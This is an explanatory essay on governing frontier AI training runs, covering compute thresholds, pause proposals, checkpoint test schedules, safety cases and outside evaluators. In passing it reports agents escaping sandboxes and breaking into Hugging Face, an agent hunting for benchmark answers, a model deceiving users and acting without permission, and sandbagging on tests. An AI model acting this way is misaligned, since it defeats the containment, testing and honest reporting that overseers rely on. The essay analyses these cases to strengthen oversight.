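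The resulting law might not be very strict. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill from Anthropic. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened to cause more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk. The incidents of 2026 did far less damage, so a regulator would have had to argue from what the models might have done next. The draft would also override state laws, whereas the proposal in Amodei's essay would let states go further than federal law in most areas.

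Mowshowitz supports the call for risk assessments but asks who would audit them and decide whether they were good enough. He expects that an unwilling developer could satisfy almost any written requirement without taking it seriously. This is especially a problem for an assessment made at the start of training, because the regulator has no finished model to check the developer's claims against. The value of such an assessment would depend on what the regulator knew about the developer's sandboxes, monitoring and earlier accidents.

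Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development neither feasible nor desirable. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, quotes his reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after his essay. According to Diario TI, it relies on standards agreed between companies and gives governments no specific role, so its limits on training would bind only companies that accepted them.

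### Ceilings on training

Some people who don't believe that companies can make large runs safe enough have proposed international limits. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, published a draft international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and accept monitoring by an international technical body. Smaller runs would be exempt from these requirements.

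The ceiling is a tenth of the EU's threshold, and Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took about 38 times as much compute as the ceiling allows. The purpose is therefore to stop the frontier from advancing and to keep new models well behind it. The monitored band is more relevant to training accidents. A model with ROME's 3 billion active parameters passes 10^22 FLOP after about 560 billion tokens, which is little by current standards, so ROME's developers would very probably have had to declare the training and let outsiders monitor it. None of the laws above would have covered ROME on the basis of its compute. The band would not have covered the GPT-2 accident of 2019, since Belfield puts the largest version of GPT-2 at about 2 × 10^21 FLOP.

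The same low thresholds would also cover many projects that pose little danger. If Dalrymple's lower threshold were set near the frontier, the agreement would need far more monitors than his proposal. MIRI accepts that burden because it fears that small runs using better methods could become as dangerous as today's large ones.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", built into the equipment, that would temporarily prevent training above a critical amount of compute anywhere in the world. The paper mentions 10^25 FLOP as an example from existing policy discussions but does not commit to it. Chips might count operations and stop at a quota, work only with a licence that has to be renewed, or run only in approved groups too small for a large training run. A large cluster could also shut down automatically,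 or on a remote command, when it passed the limit.

Under this proposal, the hardware would end the run automatically, whereas most of the other schemes rely on somebody noticing a violation and acting. The drawback, as with any compute threshold, is that the hardware would respond to the number of operations rather than to what the model was doing. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept compute as an indirect measure because tests of dangerous abilities can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. They also propose chip registers, buyer checks, export controls and production limits, and they acknowledge that some of the hardware isn't ready.

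Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, described a more drastic version in October 2026, in a Mint article summarising a report they wrote with other researchers. Under their "hardwired pause", factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models. They could still make chips for running finished models (inference), including chips with an approved model's parameters built permanently into the circuits. As production of these chips grew, countries would phase out the older chips that can do both. The professors believe such a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training methods improve.

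This plan has no compute threshold for individual runs. It tries to remove the means of frontier training altogether, except perhaps in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use the older type of chip for declared work. It would prevent new accidents in frontier training as long as countries kept to it. But the models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested, which mostly requires inference, so the newer chips alone would not have prevented the attack. Whether it could have happened under the plan would depend on who approved the models and what uses they allowed.

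All three plans need cooperation between rival governments, especially the United States and China, and ways to detect cheating. A national rule needs less agreement but covers only developers within that government's reach. Among the proposals for national rules, only Amodei's outline and Belfield's later stage would let an official block a particular frontier run without banning frontier training in general.

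In the table, "yes" means the rule places a direct duty or limit on training, and "in part" means its duties during training depend on contested wording or on a voluntary code. "No" means the rule mainly determines which developers or models are subject to publication, testing or release controls.

| Reaches the run? | Rule and status | Trigger | Before or during training | At release | Who could stop a run |
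|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Executive Order 14110, revoked January 2025 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological data | Notice of plans, security measures and test results | No approval needed | Developer only |
| Yes | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | 10^26 operations and over $100 million; separate test for fine-tuning | Security, safety protocol and shutdown capability | Risk assessment and safeguards, also before internal use | Developer; a court if the attorney general sued |
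| Yes | Belfield's proposal, 2024 | Frontier runs, 10^26 FLOP at the time | Safety case, later approval | Tests, later approval | Regulator |
| Yes | Amodei's principles, November 2026 | Frontier developers; capability thresholds | Risk assessment when training starts; embedded evaluators | Mandatory tests and audits | Regulator |
| Yes | MIRI draft agreement, 2025 | 10^22 FLOP for monitoring, 10^24 for the ban | Declaration and monitoring below the ceiling | Not its main concern | Governments, with an international body |
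| Yes | Compute Pause Button, 2025 | A critical amount of compute, not fixed | Limits in chips, licences and supply controls | Some hardware could restrict deployment | Authorities or the hardware itself |
| Yes | Hardwired pause, 2026 | A chip's ability to train frontier models | No new training-capable chips | Inference on approved models | Governments, through chip supply |
| In part | EU AI Act, in force, with voluntary Code of Practice | 10^25 FLOP | Early notice; Code adds tests and a duty to stop if risks are unacceptable | Full risk assessment; Commission can restrict or withdraw the model | Developer; no express power for the Commission |
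| No | SB 53, in force | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Published framework, reports on internal use | Transparency report | Developer only |
| No | RAISE Act, effective January 2027 | Close to SB 53 | Published framework, incident reports | Transparency duties | Developer only |
| No | SB 315, enacted 2026 | Frontier developers | Safety framework | Transparency duties | Developer only |
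| No | FRONTIER Act, bill | 10^26 operations; more duties by revenue and spending | Framework and audits; continuous outside assessment for the largest | Transparency reports | Developer, as far as its transparency duties go |
| No | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | 10^25 FLOP plus revenue or spending | Security and regular risk reports | Outside tests; government could block deployment | Developer only |
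| No | Executive Order 14409, in force | Cyber ability, not compute | No duties | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | Developer only |

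## What can be checked while a model is training?

A regulator with the power to block a training run, as Amodei proposes, would need evidence for its decision. The only evidence before the run starts is a plan, but once it is under way there are checkpoints to test. When a stage ends, someone has to decide whether the model may get tools, more training or users. Developers already do some of this checking, and OpenAI has expanded its checks considerably since the summer of 2026.

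### Reviewing the plan

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models "before and during training" where appropriate. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) lists what they could disclose in advance. A company would give the dates of the run, the compute it expects to use, a description of the data and the abilities it expects the model to have. It would also describe the cluster's location, owner and security, and explain how it will watch for dangerous abilities during training. It would name the teams that will test the model and say how many weeks they will have.

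A reviewer can check these figures against each other. If a developer declares a run of 10^26 FLOP over 100 days for a model with 400 billion parameters, the run needs 1.2 × 10^19 useful FLOP/s, or about 29,000 chips at the rate of 4 × 10^14 used earlier. If the plan lists only 10,000 chips of that speed, it has left something out. If it lists 15 trillion tokens of text, C = 6ND accounts for 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the reviewer should ask what the other 6.4 × 10^25 is for. It could be for RL with tools, which would require very different precautions. Belfield recommends comparing the model's expected abilities with the run's duration, compute and dataset size in the same way, since a mismatch would at least be a reason to ask questions.

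Companies may object that competitors could use such a plan to work out their costs and release dates, and that attackers could learn from it where to strike. Belfield proposes that companies publish less than they tell the government. For example, a company could say publicly that its security is adequate but tell only the government which of five standard security levels it has reached.

Advance notice gives testers time to prepare. It also creates a record, so if a company promised outside testers six weeks and gave them one week, anyone could point that out afterwards. But reviewing the plan is a poor way to find mistakes the developer doesn't know about, such as the gaps in OpenAI's sandboxes in May 2026.

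### Testing a checkpoint

To test a checkpoint, the developer loads a copy of it on separate, isolated machines. Testers give the copy tasks that stand in for something dangerous, such as breaking into a practice computer system, and compare how often it succeeds with a level chosen in advance. Training can continue during the tests, but the results then apply to an earlier version of the model.

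A low score doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks the ability. A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, so it may respond to a task by writing more tasks. It may also succeed only rarely. If it manages a break-in once in 100 attempts, a tester who tries ten times will see only failures about 90 percent of the time.

Testers therefore need to train the copy further before they test it, first to follow instructions and then, ideally, on the kind of task they are worried about. According to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a forum summary of the company's 2023 draft policy, OpenAI intended to do this and to test the resulting model with and without its safeguards. It is hard to know when to stop, because a better method or another week of training might reveal more. The extra training also produces a model specialised in those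 worrying tasks, so testers have to guard it more closely than the original.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. It could then behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed sandbagging among the risks for which the company was still developing tests. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 recommended that developers track whether models recognise tests and that they set "specific blocking thresholds".

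The agent that escaped on 20 September 2026 guessed that its task came from a public benchmark and went looking for the answer. Recognising the test made its behaviour worse, and the attempt was easy to see in the record. A model that recognised a test and behaved well would be much harder to catch. Earlier tests missed the problem in the long-running model that misbehaved in internal use, but they may not have covered long tasks, so this is weak evidence that the model recognised it was being tested.

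Tests still catch some problems. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why the company had dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model deceived users about its actions more than its predecessor did and went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. It failed whether or not it knew it was being tested. A bad result like this is more informative than a good one, because a model could also get a good result by behaving better when it knows it is being tested.

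Extra training partly counters sandbagging. If the training rewards success at hacking tasks, a model that was holding back should start to show what it can do. Extra training doesn't help with tests of conduct, because it changes the behaviour the testers want to measure.

### How far apart the tests can be

Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods. The rule applied during a training run as well as at its end. Anthropic has since replaced that policy, and the version in force since February 2026 relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. The old rule is still useful to examine because any schedule based on multiples of compute has the same weakness.

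Take a 100-day run at constant speed, with the last test on the last day. A quarter of the compute is done by day 25, a quarter of that by about day 6, and a quarter of that by day 1.6. Three of the four tests fall in the first 25 days, when the model is least capable, and the developer then trains for 75 days without one. In general, if tests come at every k-fold increase in a run of T days, the last gap is

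T × (1 − 1/k)

This is 75 percent of the run when k = 4 and 50 percent when k = 2, the interval in OpenAI's 2023 draft.

Anthropic's policy also required a test at least every three months. That limit would not have helped here, since 75 days is less than three months. A shorter one would:

| Rule | Days on which tests fall | Longest gap | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fourfold increase | 1.6, 6, 25, 100 | 75 days | 4 |
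| Fourfold, and at least every three months | 1.6, 6, 25, 100 | 75 days | 4 |
| Every doubling | 1.6, 3, 6, 12.5, 25, 50, 100 | 50 days | 7 |
| Fourfold, and at least every 30 days | 1.6, 6, 25, 55, 85, 100 | 30 days | 6 |
| Fourfold, and at least every 10 days | 1.6, 6, 16, 25, then every 10 days to 95, and 100 | 10 days | 12 |

With one fewer test, testing at least every 30 days works better than testing at each doubling of compute because it puts the tests late in the run. To keep gaps to ten days or less with a compute rule alone, a developer would have to test at every 11 percent increase in compute. That would take about 40 tests, most of them in the first weeks.

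The danger of a long gap between tests depends on how fast abilities appear. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in the model's instructions, which emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. It argues that another important ability could emerge over a threefold increase or less, so a fourfold interval might be too wide. In the 100-day run, such an ability could begin to appear on day 26 and be complete by day 78, 22 days before the next test. The in-context learning example comes from research on a general skill rather than a dangerous one, so it shows only that fast emergence is possible.

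Developers can allow for the gap by setting the alarm well below the level they consider dangerous. If a model that sets off the alarm still needs at least four times as much compute to become dangerous, a fourfold interval between tests is safe. But somebody has to estimate that margin before the run, and the estimate is least reliable for abilities that nobody has seen. Testing also takes time. If a thorough test takes ten days, the result for day 25 arrives on day 35, when the model has had 40 percent more compute.

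A compute schedule can also miss a run altogether. If a developer's new run uses three times the compute of its last tested model and the methods are unchanged, the fourfold rule never requires a test. The schedule also doesn't depend on what the compute is used for. Suppose the last 20 days of the 100-day run are RL with tools. When the model gets the tools, its latest test is 55 days old under the fourfold rule and still five days old under the ten-day rule. A test on day 80, just before that stage, would be more useful than most of the others, and the EU's code of practice would allow a schedule built around it.

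### What a 2 percent share would buy

Dalrymple wanted to reserve part of each run's compute for inspectors but did not say how much. If the share were 2 percent, inspectors of a 10^26 FLOP run would have 2 × 10^24 FLOP. On the 100-day run, that is the whole cluster for two days, or about 580 of the 29,000 chips for all 100 days.

Generating a token with the 400-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10^11 FLOP, so the inspectors' share is enough to generate 2.5 trillion tokens. If a long task with tools takes 100,000 tokens, they can make 25 million attempts, or about 2 million at each of the 12 tests in the ten-day schedule. An action that the model takes once in a million attempts would appear about twice per test, provided the test gives the model an opportunity comparable to the one it has in training. Such rare actions matter because an RL run may also involve millions of attempts.

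The inspectors' share of the compute runs out much sooner if they have to train the checkpoint. For Llama 3.1 405B, learning to imitate good answers took roughly 1 percent as much compute as pretraining. Training on that scale would take about 10^24 FLOP here, so the inspectors could do it twice but would then have no compute left for the tests. They could not reproduce the later stages in full for a reasoning model. If those stages take 20 percent of the total compute, as they did for DeepSeek-R1, the inspectors' share covers a tenth of them.

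Inspectors would therefore have to settle for lighter training and assume that the finished model will be more capable than the checkpoint they tested. A regulator could ask the developer to do the training instead, but then the inspectors would depend on the developer's effort, and the developer has little reason to look for results that would stop its run.

### Safety cases for a training run

Whether a run should go ahead depends on the sandbox, the monitoring and the staff as well as on test results. A safety case brings all of these together. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and note that safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. Under *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers would explain why their systems are safe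 enough to develop as well as to deploy, and development includes training and fine-tuning.

A safety case is harder to make for training than for deployment because the model changes throughout the run. An engineer can test a finished aircraft to show that it is safe, but a safety case for training has to rest partly on forecasts, and a surprise halfway through can invalidate it.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI called for structured documentation before any frontier RL run continues. It would like this documentation to amount to a full safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings complexity that aviation and nuclear power don't have to deal with. OpenAI was still writing the framework that would turn its guidelines into rules.

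A simple safety case for an RL run might begin with the claim that the run will not harm anyone outside the company. Three further claims could support it. The training does not encourage harmful behaviour, the model cannot reach anything it could damage, and staff would notice trouble and stop the run in time. Each claim needs evidence, such as results from earlier runs for the first, reports from people who tried to break the isolation for the second, and records of drills for the third. The three claims correspond to alignment training, containment and monitoring, the technical areas in OpenAI's guidelines.

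A safety case makes several claims so that the run may stay safe even if one is false, as the claim about containment was in OpenAI's September run. But the protections probably don't fail independently, because a model capable enough to get through the isolation is also more likely to find ways around the monitoring. A safety case that multiplies their chances of failure would therefore be far too optimistic. If, hypothetically, each of three protections failed once in 100 runs, it would conclude that all three fail together only once in a million.

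*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of the other parts. After the team running the training writes its safety case, a colleague from outside the team writes a dissent that looks for flaws and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case in performance reviews.

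The company's internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors are to have enough access to check its claims. The company must have a plan ready to pause every run that depends on the case if someone finds a problem that undermines it, such as a new security flaw. After a serious incident, the company would investigate the cause, quickly tell any outsiders affected, and publish its findings. OpenAI was still introducing these practices when it published them.

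The written dissent and the individual vetoes seem the most valuable parts, because the dissent gives someone the job of disagreeing and a veto lets one worried executive block a decision without persuading the others. But everyone with a veto works for the company and has a stake in its success. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff. He calls the guidelines a good list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worries about safety arguments based on lists of known risks.

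He also wants an attempt to count as an incident even if it is blocked. OpenAI's record supports him on this. The first agent that tried to break out in May 2026 failed, and other agents succeeded within three weeks. Investigating the failed attempt would have given the company its earliest chance to find the weak point.

The guidelines cover RL training only, as The Indian Express notes, so a model already in use falls outside them.

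### Deciding whether the next stage may begin

*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's development and use into three stages, which are research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next, and the review covers the safeguards as well as the model. OpenAI wants evidence of good behaviour before staff may use a model for practical work, because the model will then have much wider access.

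Along the way, the company also measures how easily people and monitoring systems can follow what a model is doing. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. Ease of monitoring is a sensible condition for moving to the next stage, because monitoring has to make up for whatever isolation the model loses there.

All training falls within the research stage, so the decision to move a pretrained model on to RL has to rest on safety cases rather than these reviews. In August 2026, OpenAI used another kind of evidence for the same decision. While its largest planned RL run was on hold, it carried out smaller runs to see how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked, according to Help Net Security. Small runs can uncover a broken sandbox or a badly designed reward with little compute, but they are less useful for revealing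 behaviour that appears only after a lot of RL, which is another form of the spacing problem.

The start of an RL run is a practical point for a mandatory decision on whether a model may advance, because a developer that is refused keeps the pretrained model and most of its investment. When OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, it also kept the underlying base model and planned to try again with more RL, so it lost only the later training.

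Two OpenAI proposals from late November would add a decision before OpenAI or its competitors build a more capable model. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports Pachocki's call for a common standard that sets a first limit on development and specifies what developers must achieve before passing it. He wants that requirement to concern how well they can understand and monitor AI behaviour. A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, starting with reliable monitoring, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Both proposals depend on other companies agreeing.

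### Who decides whether a run passes

Companies have written most of the rules for these checks themselves, and the rules vary a lot. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR's review of twelve company policies, finds that nine specify when or how often to test, seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities, and eight set conditions for halting development. METR lists none of the three for xAI, although the company's training runs are large.

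A commitment to stop means little if the company can decide that the condition for stopping hasn't been met. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can approve or reject its advice. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the California and EU rules. That framework's main risk processes apply to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models in internal use, so a state that can fine the company for breaking it probably couldn't fine the company for starting an RL run with a weak safety case.

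On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can see checkpoints, source code and training data where their work requires it. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Goodfire will analyse models while they are training, and Apollo will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers.

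Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. They will examine, among other claims, whether training avoided giving the models a reason to undermine their safeguards. A safety case needs this kind of claim, and a company can't credibly certify it for itself. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It may say when OpenAI has refused. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

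METR has a similar arrangement at Anthropic, with "employee-like access" that excludes some subjects, including model design. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes that agreement and reports METR's statement that OpenAI redacted some of its findings from an earlier pilot. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a leak of model designs would help competitors and could spread dangerous methods. But a model's design can affect how easy it is to monitor, so an assessor who can't discuss the design may be unable to explain why a run is unsafe.

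Some reviewers can veto an OpenAI run, but none of the four organisations can. If they report that a safety case is weak, the company can still go ahead. They also have no agreed standard for judging a safety case. Nobody has published limits on how often a sandbox may fail, how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, or how old a test result may be when a model first receives tools. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027. It could set these limits, but the companies would then be writing the tests they have to pass.

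## Where should a threshold be set, and how should it move?

Safety cases and checkpoint tests take skilled people's time, so a rule has to select the runs that need this scrutiny. Dalrymple left both his thresholds blank. Any number he had chosen in 2023 would probably be out of date by now, because developers use more compute and get more capability out of each operation every year.

### Above, at or below the largest runs

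Heim and Koessler compare three places to set a threshold relative to the frontier, meaning the largest training runs at the time. In 2024 they put the frontier at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. A threshold above it would cover only models trained with more compute than any existing model. Their abilities are the hardest to predict, and there would be few of them, so a regulator could study each one closely. But the threshold would not cover an existing model that turned out to be dangerous.

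A threshold at the frontier also covers the best current models, so a government can check developers' claims that those models are safe. A threshold below the frontier, at 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP in 2024, leaves a wide margin in case older models are more dangerous than people thought. But it burdens many developers whose models turn out to be harmless, and the regulator has to read all their reports.

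The frontier has since risen about tenfold. If the outside estimate of almost 10^27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra is right, a threshold above the frontier would now have to be at least 10^27 FLOP. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP was at the frontier when legislators chose it but is now well below the frontier.

A threshold above the frontier seems too high for inspections aimed at training accidents. The main model behind the Hugging Face attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already had, so it could easily have fallen below such a threshold. A threshold above the frontier makes more sense for a ban, because safeguards are most likely to be too weak for a model larger than any people have handled before.

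Heim and Koessler also suggest setting the threshold perhaps ten times lower to allow for better methods after pretraining, which they say can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They did not expect such methods to substitute for whole generations of scaling, an expectation that now looks doubtful. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model.

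### How many models a fixed number would cover

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will pass various compute thresholds by the end of 2028. It starts with the total compute available for AI, which it projects will grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of the 6.3-fold annual growth in training compute from 2017 to 2023 and a 3.4-fold forecast based on chips and data centres, with the forecast given three times as much weight.

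They then assign 40 percent of the compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in the two years after. They divide it among models of different sizes according to past patterns. In 2023, for instance, about 90 percent of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest. The largest run's share of the year's training compute has varied a lot, so they draw it at random, mostly from between 5 and 50 percent. Repeating the calculation 1,000 times gives a median and a 90 percent range:

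| Models counted | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All released so far above 10^25 FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| All released so far above 10^26 FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| All released so far above 10^27 FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| New that year, within a factor of ten of the largest | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

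Kumar and Manning's ranges contain every actual count from 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because they fitted the method to data from those years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead extrapolates from the size of the largest run. Its median forecast of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027 is close to theirs, but its low and high scenarios are 10 and 80. For 2030, its median is 235, with scenarios of 61 and 528. Both forecasts draw on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their similar medians for 2027 are weaker evidence than if they had used separate data.

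Both forecasts probably understate the work for inspectors of training runs. They count models that the public knows about, but developers also train models they don't intend to release, such as the OpenAI research models that escaped in May 2026. Epoch AI also counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3. An inspector concerned about RL with tools would have to treat R1's training as a separate run that could cause an accident.

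Erben and colleagues advise the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP and concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Kumar and Manning's median estimates are that about 17 models will pass 10^26 during 2026 and 23 more during 2027, so in 2027 the new models alone would exceed that range.

### Following the largest run

The last row of the table hardly changes from year to year. If a rule covered every new model within a factor of ten of the largest so far, a regulator could plan for about 15 models a year, with a range of about 6 to 35. The threshold would rise automatically as developers trained larger models.

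Whether a threshold should rise with the largest training run depends on the source of the danger. If accidents happen mainly because a new model has abilities nobody has prepared for, inspectors should focus on the most advanced models as the frontier moves. If the danger is a particular ability, such as breaking out of a sandbox, a model with that ability needs the same precautions in 2028 as in 2026. A threshold that follows the largest run would release that model from inspection merely because someone else had trained a bigger one.

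A threshold tied to the largest known run would also depend on a figure that developers keep secret. Erben and colleagues warn that leading companies might disclose information selectively to influence the threshold. Suppose the largest known run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the rule applies from a tenth of that, 5 × 10^25. A company that announced a run of 10^27 FLOP would double the threshold to 10^26 and exempt its own models below that level from inspection. A regulator would therefore need to verify the largest run before using it to set the threshold.

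Tying a ban's threshold to the largest training run so far is circular, because the threshold limits how large the next run can be. A cap equal to the largest run would never move, since nobody could legally exceed it. If the cap were ten times the largest run, developers could raise their own limit by training bigger models.

### Why a fixed number loosens

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability that a given amount of compute buys. If it grows by a factor of g each year, a run of C operations after t years is worth

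E = C × gᵗ

operations at the starting year's efficiency. E is the run's effective compute. At threefold growth, 10^26 FLOP after three years buys what 2.7 × 10^27 bought at the start. At sixfold growth, it buys what 2.2 × 10^28 did. A fixed cap therefore allows more and more capable models, even though a fixed threshold for inspections covers more and more runs.

To hold effective compute constant, a regulator would have to divide the threshold by g each year. At threefold growth, this means lowering it by about 0.3 percent a day, since 3 to the power of 1/365 is about 1.003. The required cut depends heavily on the rate:

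| Yearly growth in efficiency | What 10^26 FLOP is worth after three years | Daily cut that holds effective compute constant | Threshold after three years of cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 × 10^26 | 0.19% | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10^27 | 0.30% | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | 2.2 × 10^28 | 0.49% | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 10-fold | 10^29 | 0.63% | 10^23 |
| 60-fold | 2.2 × 10^31 | 1.1% | 4.6 × 10^20 |

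The last column shows the drawback of lowering the threshold to keep up with efficiency gains. By May 2025, Epoch AI had already found at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. At tenfold growth, a rule meant for a handful of frontier developers would cover hundreds of models after three years, including many from universities and start-ups. Heim and Koessler describe this as a dilemma, because efficiency gains are a reason both to lower the threshold for safety and to raise it to spare small developers.

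They also argue that the threshold needn't always fall as fast as efficiency rises. If companies fix the weaknesses in their software, for example, a model that escapes will find less to break into. Cheaper chips let more people afford a run of 10^26 FLOP but don't make the resulting model any more capable, so raising the threshold because chips are cheaper means accepting more risk to reduce the burden.

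Regulators could instead write the rule in effective compute. Heim and Koessler advise against this for now because there is no agreed test of performance, and a developer can measure the result only after training. A permit to start a run would then depend on a forecast of the model's performance, which compute thresholds are supposed to make unnecessary.

### How fast is efficiency rising?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year for gains in algorithmic efficiency, based on a 2024 study. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several estimates near threefold. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain a year. A study of model prices estimated about threefold, and Amodei guessed fourfold in 2025.

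Other estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly compares earlier models with later ones that match their ability using less compute. The savings range from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold a year, though the paper calls this method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds that the smallest amount of compute that has reached a given level of ability halves every two months. That rate can't continue for long at every level of ability. If a threshold of 10^26 were cut at the same rate, after three years it would be below the compute used to train the largest GPT-2, a model from 2019.

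In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2- to 50-fold. He acknowledges that the evidence is poor, because few developers disclose their training compute and there is almost no public data on the later stages of training. One of his own papers assumed that every laboratory's methods were equally good at any given time, which he now calls clearly false. A critic has argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than his estimate.

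Some of the measured gains would not loosen Dalrymple's thresholds. Ho thinks much of the progress comes from better data, including text generated by stronger models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of the abilities of the teacher model it learned from, with about 3 percent of the compute. Dalrymple's recursive count includes the teacher's training compute, which cancels this saving. A rule that counted only the distilled model's own training run would loosen much faster.

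Efficiency also doesn't rise smoothly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the gains at 2023 compute levels, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer. Cutting the threshold by a steady amount each day would make it too strict between such breakthroughs and far too loose just after one.

The same research suggests that the gains are larger in larger runs. Ho reports that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If much of the measured progress comes from using a few good methods at ever larger scale, a cap on scale might slow the gains that weaken it. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the compute used in a 10^26 FLOP run.

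### A small rise every day

Dalrymple proposes instead that the thresholds rise slightly every day, at a rate he does not specify. After a discovery that improves efficiency, his international board of experts could lower them only by a vote, through a very rapid but formal process.

How strict a cap is depends mostly on the board. Suppose the cap starts at 10^26 and rises by 0.1 percent a day, or 1.44-fold a year, while efficiency grows threefold a year. If the board's cuts offset all the gains in efficiency, the cap falls to 4.8 × 10^25 after a year, but the largest legal model still becomes moderately more capable because effective compute under the cap grows 1.44-fold. If the board makes no cuts, effective compute grows 4.3-fold a year.

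The daily rise is meant to avoid a sudden jump in ability when a pause ends. While a cap limits training runs, companies may keep buying chips, and the unused capacity is called a compute overhang. If capacity grows fivefold a year and a government lifts a cap after two years, developers can train with 5² = 25 times as much compute as before. If efficiency has also grown threefold a year, effective compute jumps by a factor of 25 × 3² = 225. Nobody would have worked with models of intermediate size, and the safeguards would date from before the pause.

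### Would chips keep piling up?

The fivefold figure is roughly the yearly growth of the largest training runs. The world's stock of AI computing capacity grows more slowly, by 2.25-fold a year in the forecast that Kumar and Manning use, from more and better chips. Two years of growth at that rate would give a fivefold jump instead of a 25-fold one. The largest runs have grown faster partly because companies have put more of their money and chips into a single run, and they would have less reason to do so if such runs were illegal.

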